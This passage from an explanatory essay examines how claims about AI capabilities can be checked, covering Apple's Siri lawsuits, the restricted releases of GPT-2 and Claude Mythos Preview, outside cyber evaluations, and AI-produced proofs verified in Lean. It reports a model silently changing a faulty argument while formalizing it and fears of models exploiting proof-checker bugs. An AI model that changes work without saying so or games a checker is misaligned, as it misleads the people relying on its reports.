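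Apple also faces such a suit. According to the law firm BFA Law, shareholders in *Tucker v. Apple* accuse the company and some of its executives of securities fraud under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Law360's *Apple Reaches $250M Deal Over Claims It Overhyped iPhone AI* reports that the consumer settlement does not end this suit. On February 25, 2026, Apple asked the court to dismiss it. Kessler Topaz, another law firm, lists the written arguments as complete and reports no ruling.

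Another firm, Bernstein Litowitz, attributes a $2.47 (1.2%) fall in Apple's share price partly to the lack of Siri news at the company's June 2025 conference. Across Apple's roughly 15 billion shares, that is about $37 billion, or 16 times the plaintiffs' estimate of what phone buyers overpaid. Actual damages would be far smaller, because only people who bought shares while the false claim was inflating the price can recover damages. Apple's share price also often moves by 1% for no obvious reason.

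Shareholders therefore have to show how much of a fall in the share price was due to the company's own news. Their experts usually use an event study, which compares the share price with the price expected from the wider market's movements. Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026), in *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions*, warn that one company's AI news now often moves its rivals' shares too, which distorts the comparison. They also report that AI cases made up more than 40% of the suits that Stanford Law School's database classed as "Current Trend" cases in 2025.

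Shareholders must also show that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about it, which the FTC does not have to do. When a company has just gone public, however, buyers can sue over a materially false statement in the official offering document without proving that the company intended to deceive them.

A 1995 law gives listed companies some protection for forecasts that come with meaningful warnings, except forecasts made in an initial share sale. It does not cover false statements about what a product can already do. Launch events often combine forecasts with claims about current abilities. When Apple presented the new Siri in June 2024, it predicted a release date and also gave the impression that it had something close to working.

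## Announcing a capability while withholding the model

iPhone owners could eventually see for themselves that the new Siri was missing. Most people never get that chance when a developer calls a model too dangerous for general use, publishes some examples of what it did and admits only a chosen group of users. A responsible company with a dangerous model would do exactly this. So would a company that wanted credit for a model nobody could test.

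### GPT-2, withheld for nine months

OpenAI's text generator GPT-2 is the best-known early case. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and could continue any opening passage with several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. In February 2019 OpenAI said it would hold the model back because people might use it to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, or automate spam and abuse. It published a research paper, a version about a twelfth of the size, and some samples. OpenAI disclosed that the most famous sample, a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, was the best of ten tries.

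OpenAI then released the model in stages, publishing a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. It gave selected research groups the larger versions early so that they could study misuse and ways of detecting machine-written text.

Many academics were annoyed. Anima Anandkumar, then head of machine-learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear, exaggerating how new the work was and stopping others from reproducing it. In August, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, built a similar full-size model, which they said cost about $50,000 in computing. They made it available for anyone to download about ten weeks before OpenAI released its own.

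When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It also cited a Cornell survey in which readers rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, only slightly above the 6.72 for the half-size version. The misuse finding mostly concerned the smaller versions. When few people have a model, a lack of misuse is weak evidence of what would have happened if everyone had it.

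Still, OpenAI probably overestimated the danger of this model. It probably didn't withhold the model to boost sales, since it had no product. But the attention may have helped it raise $1 billion from Microsoft that July.

### From a leaked draft to a public model

The public learned about Claude Mythos by accident. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported on March 26 that Anthropic had left nearly 3,000 unpublished files open to the internet, including a draft announcement of the model. Anthropic blamed human error and confirmed that it was testing the model with some customers. In the draft, Anthropic described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities," proposed giving defenders early access, and said the model was expensive to run and not ready for general release.

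The leak shows that Anthropic had planned a cautious release before any reporter asked about one. It reveals less about the company's private reasons, because Anthropic wrote the draft for the public.

The official announcement came on April 7. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In one test, Mythos Preview turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 181 times, while Claude Opus 4.6 had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to look for serious flaws overnight and found a complete, working attack the next morning. The company said this ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, not from training specifically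 for it.

Anthropic argued that such abilities would soon spread, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely, so defenders needed a head start, which Project Glasswing was meant to provide. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorganChase among the launch partners. In it, Anthropic also promises to donate $4 million to open-source security groups, in addition to the free credits.

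More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Carlini and colleagues described only a few. Bruce Schneier, a prominent writer on computer security, called the published examples "a highlight reel" in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), an essay written with David Lie. He wanted to know how often the model had reported flaws that did not exist. Anthropic had said that its contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. But the model had first checked its own findings, and staff had then sent the most serious ones to the contractors, so the 89% figure is weak evidence about the unfiltered output.

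Anthropic offered a partial substitute for the missing details. For some of the unpatched flaws, it published a hash, a short string computed from a document. Nobody can work back from the string to the document, or find a different document that gives the same string. When Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can confirm that it existed in April. The company promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maker.

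Anthropic said on May 22 that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the main safeguard, which passes questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Selected partners got the same model, named Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards removed.

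Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had earlier considered no existing safeguards sufficient. The company released a public version nine weeks later.

Three days later, the US government imposed export controls on both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to bar foreign nationals and could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Access returned on July 1. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, a note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that, by Anthropic's account, the government was concerned about a possible way around the safeguards.

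### What outsiders measured

Finding a flaw (discovery) and turning it into a working attack (exploitation) are different skills, and much of the argument about Mythos Preview comes from confusing them. The outside evidence is much stronger for exploitation than for discovery.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on a set of hacking puzzles and a simulated attack on a company's network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, 2026). Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 benchmarks, most of them measuring exploitation, into a single index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025.

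| Measure | Mythos Preview | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-level hacking puzzles | 73% solved | No model could solve any before April 2025 |
| Simulated network attack, average progress | 22 of 32 steps | Claude Opus 4.6: 16 steps |
| Same attack, completed | 3 of 10 attempts | No earlier model had completed it |
| Epoch's index, months ahead of trend | 7 (90% interval 3 to 13) | GPT-5.5: 3 (1 to 5) |

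The model succeeded in three of ten attempts, a sample so small that its true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The simulated network had no staff defending it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute said it could not be sure that the model would succeed against a well-defended system. But the model was still making progress when it reached the institute's computing limit, so the result may understate what a patient attacker could do.

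The model failed a second simulation, of an industrial site. But Epoch AI reports that the version Anthropic gave its partners in April completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed all ten. Some outsiders had tested an earlier, weaker version.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI*, wrote that a UK group had found OpenAI's latest public model just as powerful as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI agrees that GPT-5.5 was very close to the early version of Mythos Preview, but finds the April version much better at exploitation. Several of the benchmarks first used to compare the models were nearly saturated, which hid the gap. On ExploitBench, which was not saturated, Mythos Preview achieved the most serious result on 16 to 18 of 41 flaws, and GPT-5.5 on one or two.

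Discovery is harder to judge. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 organizations, and the total was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. A better model could have caused the increase, but so could more spending on the search. Carlini and colleagues said that a thousand runs on one operating system had cost under $20,000 and turned up several dozen findings. At $20,000 each, Anthropic's $100 million in credits would pay for 5,000 such searches. Older models would presumably have found many flaws too with that much money.

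Firefox's security fixes help separate the effect of the harness from that of the new model. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reports in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that Firefox's developers fixed 25 security flaws in January. They fixed about 65 a month in February and March, when they had Opus 4.6 and a new harness, and 423 in April with Mythos Preview. Wiblin concludes that the harness and the new model both made a large difference. The estimate is crude because the developers may also have run many more searches in April.

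The result was the opposite for curl, a program that transfers data over the internet. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better at finding flaws than earlier tools. Developers have checked curl so thoroughly that there may have been little left to find, although the security company Aisle says its own system found six more flaws afterward.

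Aisle also supplied the skeptics' favorite evidence, a test in which small, cheap models recognized flaws that Anthropic had used as examples. Its researchers showed the models the relevant code and gave them hints. All eight models recognized one of the flaws, but only one model fully recognized the other. When Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, gave older models the right files without hints, none of them found either flaw. Aisle's test therefore shows that a good harness can make up for much of a model's weakness, but not that the cheap models would have found the flaws when simply told to look for some, as Mythos Preview did.

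Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws is probably mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter. That would save human reviewers a lot of time, but it is a smaller advance than many readers inferred from the April announcement.

### Danger as a selling point

Calling a model too dangerous to sell implies at least as much ability as calling it the best in the world, but it sounds like an admission. Such a claim is also newsworthy. The Mythos reports pushed down some companies' share prices and led US officials to call a meeting with bank chiefs, which no benchmark score had done. The developer can also cite the danger as a respectable reason for withholding evidence of the model's ability.

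Anthropic may also have given up very little by restricting the model. In its own draft, the company said the model was expensive to run and not ready for general release, so it might have had to ration access anyway. Its invitation-only security program gave early access to some of the world's richest software buyers, who would have to pay for the model once their free credits ran out. The program can look much like a sales event described in the leaked files, an invitation-only retreat at an English manor where European chief executives would try unreleased Claude capabilities.

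Schneier's *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* calls the launch "very much a PR play" and says it worked. OpenAI soon announced that its GPT-5.4-Cyber was also too dangerous for the general public, and Schneier guessed that OpenAI wanted some of the same attention. On this view, the public version arrived once the warning had drawn the intended publicity. Stan adds that both companies were also offering free tools to attract developers during the two weeks when they were issuing warnings and filing to list their shares.

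In September, the investor Michael Burry, famous for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 crash, questioned why the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had been calling for AI development to slow down. Lenta.ru's *Страх перед темпами развития ИИ связали с саморекламой OpenAI и Anthropic* (2026) reports his view that the two companies were seeking trillion-dollar valuations and using these calls to raise their own price. IBTimes UK's *Michael Burry Blasts OpenAI and Anthropic Chiefs Over Doomsday Talk* (2026) adds that such warnings could help established companies against competitors. For example, strict safety rules would be easier to follow for a company with hundreds of lawyers.

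The danger can be real even if the announcement is also advertising, since an advertisement works better when the product lives up to it. In the May interview *Bruce Schneier, Claude Mythos* (2026), Schneier summed up Mythos as both real and marketing. The outside tests therefore rebut only the claim that the model was ordinary, and cannot show why Anthropic held it back.

Schneier (2026) does go too far in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, a June post, when he says it is "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He complained in the same post that Anthropic would not release the details needed to judge its data. Without those details, the claim that Mythos was better was unproven, which is roughly what Epoch AI concluded three days later.

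### What the restriction cost

For nine weeks, Anthropic gave up sales by withholding a model that many programmers would have paid for and selling them a weaker one. These lost sales are weaker evidence of the model's capability than they seem, because a developer with a worse model would give up less by withholding it.

If the publicity from a restricted release is worth 5, a developer whose model would have earned 2 in the meantime gains 3 by withholding it, while one whose model would have earned 10 loses 5. Spence's condition for an informative signal is that it costs more for those who lack the quality, but withholding costs more for the developer with the more valuable model. Forgone revenue is therefore poor evidence that a model is good. It can be evidence of caution, but only after someone else has shown that the model would have sold well. The tests by the AI Security Institute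 and others help Anthropic here because they make it more likely that the company gave up something valuable.

How much revenue Anthropic gave up by withholding Mythos Preview depends on its supply of computing power. If its chips were already busy serving other models, selling Mythos Preview widely would mostly have replaced one source of revenue with another. Its prices fit a shortage of computing power. *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter report, says Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens in June, 40% of what Mythos Preview had cost in April. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 and $40 for the November version. A company short of computing power would charge a high price at first and lower it as the model became cheaper to run. But a company might also charge a high price because its first customers could afford it.

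The export controls were a clearer cost. Anthropic had spent two months telling officials that models of this kind were dangerous, and then lost all revenue from its newest ones for more than two weeks when the government acted on a similar worry. A company that exaggerates danger to impress investors runs the same risk, and also makes statements that future regulators and plaintiffs can quote. Burry has to account for this risk, because the threat of a government shutdown ought to lower a company's valuation. His charge also fits OpenAI less well, because by September the company had postponed its listing until after 2026.

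Some critics gave Anthropic credit for withholding the model. Gary Marcus, who has long been skeptical of claims about language models, praised its "admirable restraint" in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*. Schneier and Lie called the decision "evidence of seriousness". Both essays objected mainly that a private company was making the decision alone. The partners' praise is weaker evidence than it seems, because Google and Amazon are large investors in Anthropic. Google also competes with Anthropic, though, and would otherwise have little reason to flatter a bad model.

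Wiblin thought it was 50/50 whether people had overstated Mythos Preview's abilities, and he withdrew his April description of it as "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth". He also argued that it matters little to the public whether Mythos Preview was far ahead of its rivals, because the danger would be greater if several companies had models this good. He is right about the danger, but his argument undercuts the case for one company withholding its model, because attackers could use another company's.

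### Evidence that would separate caution from advertising

How long a company restricts a model is informative when compared with its stated reason for doing so. Anthropic said in April that defenders needed time to secure their software. Schneier noted on June 8 that almost none of the flaws Anthropic had reported were patched, and Anthropic released the public version the next day. If patching was the only reason to wait, Anthropic released the model too early. Its defense has to be that the new safeguards gave enough protection without the patches, and the government's complaint about those safeguards three days later made that defense awkward.

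Mythos 5.1, the version with fewer safeguards, is a better test of whether Anthropic's restrictions reflect caution or advertising. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 was still limited to vetted partners in September, almost five months after the first announcement. By then the restriction was attracting few headlines, yet Anthropic was still turning away security companies that would presumably have paid. This fits caution better than advertising, though a "vetted partners only" label may have some commercial value.

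Rivals' releases in the meantime show whether the restriction did any good. A full-size copy of GPT-2 was public for ten weeks without obvious harm, which counts against OpenAI's original fears. GPT-5.5 is a less useful comparison for Mythos Preview because it was weaker at exploitation, the skill that caused most of the alarm. No visible disaster followed GPT-5.5's release, but Wiblin points out that safeguards may have worked, attackers may have been slow to adopt it, or successful break-ins may have gone unnoticed.

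In September, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with a score of 100% on ExploitBench, well above Mythos Preview's. Anthropic was therefore right that others would soon have the same ability. Withholding Mythos Preview could have given defenders a head start of five months at most, unless OpenAI's safeguards kept ordinary customers from using the abilities the benchmark measured.

The hashes allow a more direct check. Anthropic had until August 20 to publish the document for any flaw it had reported by April 7. The promise was believable when Anthropic made it, because a company that was bluffing would have been unlikely to set a deadline that would expose it. But Anthropic chose which flaws to include, so even if every document matched its hash, Schneier's question about false alarms would remain unanswered. An audit of a random sample of the model's raw reports would answer it much better.

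The best evidence that a developer withheld a model out of concern for safety would be that it did so without publicity. A company interested only in publicity has no reason to hold back a dangerous model quietly, or to leave the danger out of its announcement. Even if a leak or a lawsuit showed that a developer had done so, cost or unfinished work could still explain the delay, since companies always have some unreleased internal models. Records of what its managers said to one another at the time would be more convincing than their public statements.

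## Demonstrations that outsiders can check

Most people had to judge Claude Mythos Preview from a few published examples and some tests by others who had access to it. By contrast, people can check a published mathematical proof without the developer's permission, and whether it is correct doesn't depend on anyone's reputation. People can still make false claims about a correct proof, as OpenAI staff did in October 2025.

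### Old solutions announced as new

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website listing the problems posed by Paul Erdős, a prolific Hungarian mathematician. In 2025 another mathematician, Mehtaab Sawhney, typed one of them into ChatGPT, which found an existing paper that solved it. He and Mark Sellke, who had recently joined OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find existing solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to 11 others.

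This was useful work, but later descriptions overstated it. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Sellke described ten problems as "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim, according to The Decoder. Bloom called it "a dramatic misrepresentation". His site listed a problem as open if he didn't know of a solution, and the model had found papers he had missed. Weil deleted the post.

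Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had taken answers from the internet and passed them off as its own. The charge of passing them off is unfair, because the model's response to Sawhney gave the source of the answer, a detail OpenAI's staff left out.

A proof checker would not have caught the mistake, because the solutions could all be correct without being new. Bloom could correct Weil quickly because the claim was specific and there was published work on the problems.

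OpenAI was more careful in May 2026, when it announced its disproof of the unit-distance conjecture. It reported that outside mathematicians had checked the argument and written a companion paper explaining it. The company also published supporting remarks from several people, including Bloom, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. His support counted for more than most people's because he had publicly corrected the company seven months earlier.

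### How a computer checks a proof

Mathematicians normally check a proof by reading it and arguing about it. Quanta Magazine describes a rapid exchange on Bloom's site in which a commenter thought he had found a flaw in a solution and the solver convinced him that he hadn't. Experts can take months to check a long proof, so a company that publishes hundreds at once will run out of experts willing to check them.

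Outsiders can check a formal proof without doing most of the reading. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean users write a theorem's statement and then its proof as code. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. AI has made such code much easier to write. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) links to instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can use to verify their own results.

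"Checked in Lean" can still mean less than it seems to. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, set out four questions to ask about AI-written Lean code in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

1. Does the statement in the code match the theorem in the paper?
2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors?
3. Does the code prove that statement, and not a subtly altered one?
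4. Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean?

Buzzard illustrates the first question with two lines of Lean code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. In Lean, zero is a natural number, so the coded statement fails when *a*, *b* and *c* are all zero. People would notice this error quickly, because nobody could prove the statement. An error that made the theorem easier to prove would be worse, because a model might well prove the coded statement and the error could go unnoticed.

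Some statements are very hard to inspect. When the startup Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, an enormous theorem in algebra, the formal statement of the theorem depended on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully.

Compiling a formal proof can also take more than a laptop. In September 2026 an internal Anthropic model produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Buzzard had been working on himself, as he explains in *FLT* (2026). The code ran to 13 million lines and his computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. He could then confirm that the proof compiled, but only with help from the company whose claim he was checking.

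Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that bugs in Lean became a bigger worry in 2026 because AI models had become very good at finding them. Some people feared that a model would exploit a bug instead of writing a proof, though Breitner hasn't seen one do so without being asked. Lean's developers now encourage people to run several independent checkers. Breitner wrote one, called con-leche, that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

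### From First Proof to invariant subspaces

The evidence from early 2026 was much messier. In February, eleven mathematicians published *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), which contained ten questions from their own research whose answers had never appeared online. They invited anyone to try the questions and released their own solutions about a week later.

OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company said that at least five of its proofs were probably correct. It had thought the same of a sixth until it read the organizers' comments and other mathematicians' analysis. Its staff sometimes suggested strategies for the model to retry, and for some problems they picked the best of a few attempts. OpenAI admitted that the process fell short of a properly controlled evaluation.

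The organizers also found some solutions nearly impossible to vet and often couldn't tell how much of the work was the AI's, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department. So for the second batch, in June, they ran every test themselves and allowed no human input after the start. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 30 expert referees graded 39 solutions from four systems without knowing which system had written each one. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a solution that passed.

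The referees noticed that the systems tended to set out routine steps in great detail and rush through the hardest ones. In several solutions to one problem, the systems borrowed phrasing from the problem author's earlier paper, sometimes line by line, without citing it.

Later results were far more important, and most came with computer-checked proofs.

| Published | Result | Published as | Main check |
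|---|---|---|---|
| May | OpenAI: disproof of the unit-distance conjecture | Paper and companion paper | Outside mathematicians |
| September 8 | OpenAI: Navier–Stokes | Paper and Lean code | Lean |
| October 6 | OpenAI: 372 results | 722 papers, many with Lean code | Lean for some, readers for the rest |
| October 26 | OpenAI: local smoothing conjecture | Written proof and Lean code | Lean |
| November 20 | Alpöge, with Claude: Riemann hypothesis | 17 million lines of Lean code | Several independent checkers |
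| December 2 | Anthropic: invariant subspaces | Five-page paper | Anthropic's researchers, then proof checkers |

The October 6 release was the hardest to check because it was so large. By October 10, Leech and colleagues had counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results. They also counted three withdrawn proofs and 14 others that had needed repairs, which they consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. The withdrawn papers had a sign error and no Lean code.

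In November, Buzzard wrote that 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, but that in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. Buzzard had no reason to think that the remaining code would fail his tests, but many of the results had not yet gone through them.

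The local smoothing conjecture, from 1991, concerns how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, the company's models found the proof on October 18, and the company had formalized it in Lean by the next day. The result also settles two other central questions of analysis in every dimension: Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle. Mathematicians did not settle the three-dimensional case of the Kakeya conjecture until 2025.

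The Riemann proof was checked in public. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, where experts had vetted it, so Levent Alpöge could not have made it easier to prove. The Lean and Mathlib communities report that dozens of people compiled the code and got the same output. Two separate tools confirmed that it proved Mathlib's statement, and con-leche and other checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. These checks used an inert copy, so malicious code in the original could not interfere.

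*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) also describes a conventional proof posted the same day as the Lean one. Alessandro Masullo wrote its 940 pages without AI, and the mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading them for months. Within about eight hours of the draft going online, several people had reported problems that AI models helped them find. The Lean proof's 17 million lines, which nobody had read, were certified in about a day.

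Anthropic's December result is much easier to interpret. The invariant subspace problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some smaller closed subspace, other than zero, into itself. An internal model built an operator that doesn't. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026) reports that the paper is signed by Claude, so Anthropic clearly meant to show what its model can do.

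### What a correct proof leaves out

A correct proof establishes that the theorem is true, but it doesn't show how many other problems the developer tried. The unit-distance disproof came from testing a model on "a collection of Erdős problems", and it is weaker evidence of the model's reliability if the collection held 500 problems than if it held five.

The cost can also be very different from what the result suggests. OpenAI executives said the Navier–Stokes result cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Leech and colleagues guess, very roughly, that each October result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. OpenAI tried about 11 problems for each one on which it published a result, so if failures cost as much as successes, each published result cost about $1,100 to $11,000. That would still be very cheap for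 a result on an open problem in mathematics.

How much of the work people did matters most for judging the model. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The Riemann proof took Alpöge months of repeated work with Claude. By his account, reported in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the work. The October papers are therefore better evidence of what a model can do alone, even though the Riemann hypothesis is the more famous result.

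Alpöge also wrote that the timing of his announcement was "subject to a constraint to respect" and that he had discussed it with Anthropic's leadership. Torres does not say what the constraint was. It could have been the company's share sale, which ended the day before, but his wording would fit a promise to a collaborator equally well. Either way, Anthropic knew the announcement was coming, which makes it look somewhat more like a demonstration by the company.

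A proof from an unreleased model also leaves people unsure how capable the models they can use are. After OpenAI announced its ten results in August, public models from OpenAI and Anthropic proved one of them, the existence of nonsofic groups, in ordinary chat windows. Zvi Mowshowitz collects such reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Knowing which problem a model can solve is a large hint, so this doesn't show that the public models were as good as the unreleased one, but it suggests that part of OpenAI's lead came from being the first to ask a model for the proof.

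A written argument may be wrong even when the Lean proof is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², when the correct factors are (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Asked to put this argument into Lean, the model used the correct factors without mentioning the change and produced a valid proof. Anyone who saw only that the code compiled might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

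Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. In one lemma, the paper claims a bound that requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean code proves a weaker bound that requires five. They do not claim that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. The mismatch therefore hardly affects what the proof shows about OpenAI's model, though it matters to a mathematician who wants to use that lemma.

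### Objections to the way OpenAI released its results

On September 21, OpenAI gave no details of the 100 or more open problems its internal model had solved, so researchers were left wondering whether the problem they had spent years on was among them. Mathematicians had already issued a protest statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, and OpenAI's response led to the creation of the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) stresses that the group's nine members are unpaid and free to criticize OpenAI in public.

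AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which drew on more than 600 replies from mathematicians, asks AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. It also urges them not to treat mathematical results as marketing. If companies carry on anyway, AGMAI wants them to publish the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost for each result. It also wants them to say how they chose the problems and how many of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve.

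OpenAI followed only part of this advice on October 6. It released most of the results without prompts or reasoning summaries. AGMAI had asked for a repository that no AI company controls, but OpenAI used its own page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and said it was exploring community-hosted alternatives. It also promised to fund workshops and conferences on understanding the results.

The company rejected the main request. It argued that it has to keep testing internal models on mathematics to develop tools for scientists, and that it was working to release this one responsibly. The argument is somewhat persuasive, because a developer can hardly learn what a new model can do without trying it on hard problems, but it is a weaker defense of announcing the results before anyone else can use the model.

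Other complaints were about the papers themselves. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen found that one paper dwelt on routine setup and then introduced its key idea deep in the text as if it were obvious. The Lean proof did not help him understand the result. *On OpenAI's sloppiness in citations* says that another paper closely resembles passages in a 2016 article without citing it. First Proof's referees had found similar faults in June, so OpenAI had some warning.

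Mathematicians don't agree on how far to rely on formal proof. Thirty-two people from universities, government and industry met at Harvard in October to discuss AI and mathematical research. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that formal proof supplement existing practice and that subject experts guide the shared libraries. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) warns that a badly run rush to formalize everything would probably do lasting damage.

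### Who checks everything else

Few other claims about AI come with anything like a Lean proof. To check a benchmark score, an outsider needs the model, money to run it and questions that the developer hasn't seen. Each of these can make the outsider depend on the developer.

| Checker | Distortion it removes | Who pays | Who controls access |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof | Hidden human help and lenient grading | Grants and donations, some from Anthropic and OpenAI | The organizers, who test only public models |
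| ARC Prize | Practice on the test questions, and different setups for different rivals | Mainly donors | ARC Prize holds the questions; developers control unreleased models |
| Epoch AI | The developer's choice of settings and benchmarks | Mainly grants; OpenAI paid for FrontierMath | Developers, until a model is public |
| Artificial Analysis | Different tests for different companies' models | Business customers | Developers, until a model is public |
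| Official contest graders | Marking by judges the developer picked | The contest and its sponsors | The organizers |
| Government institutes | Commercial pressure on the tester | Taxpayers | Developers, before release |

First Proof has perhaps the best protection against its donors' influence. The donations from AI companies are unrestricted, the referees don't know whose work they are grading, and the people who contribute problems agree not to work or consult for AI companies for several months. But it tests only publicly available models, so it could not have checked any claim about the internal models behind the autumn's proofs.

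OpenAI's role in FrontierMath makes Epoch AI's independence more complicated, but Epoch AI can still embarrass its funder, as it did over o3's score. It is also open about what its tests miss. Its *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* says these tests cannot measure whether a model makes interesting conjectures.

Artificial Analysis, a company, runs the same tests on every leading model, including some that a developer would probably leave off its launch page. It reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index…* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the factual questions it could not answer correctly. A low hallucination rate on a launch page may instead be a share of all questions. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest makes something up on about 6% of all questions.

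When contest graders mark an AI system's answers, they remove doubt about its score but not about how it produced the answers, as the 2025 Olympiad showed. A Lean benchmark can work without graders. On the Lean project's public leaderboard, for example, anyone can submit a solution and a program verifies it.

Government institutes can test a model before release, when the results can still affect the decision to release it. In late 2024, the UK's institute (now called the AI Security Institute) and its American counterpart published joint tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The institutes depend on developers to give them unreleased models, usually under voluntary agreements, and may worry that publishing unwelcome results will mean losing access to the next model. They don't need a developer's permission when anyone can download the model. In 2025 the American institute, by then renamed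 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested several of DeepSeek's models and found that they lagged behind American ones, though the US government had an obvious interest in that conclusion.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, is meant to add private auditors. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire them by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start work before they know what to audit against. The companies will choose the auditors and presumably pay them. Companies also pay their financial auditors, but securities law sets rules for those audits and makes it risky to approve false figures. These AI auditors will probably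 look at safety procedures, so investors shouldn't assume that anyone has checked the benchmark scores.

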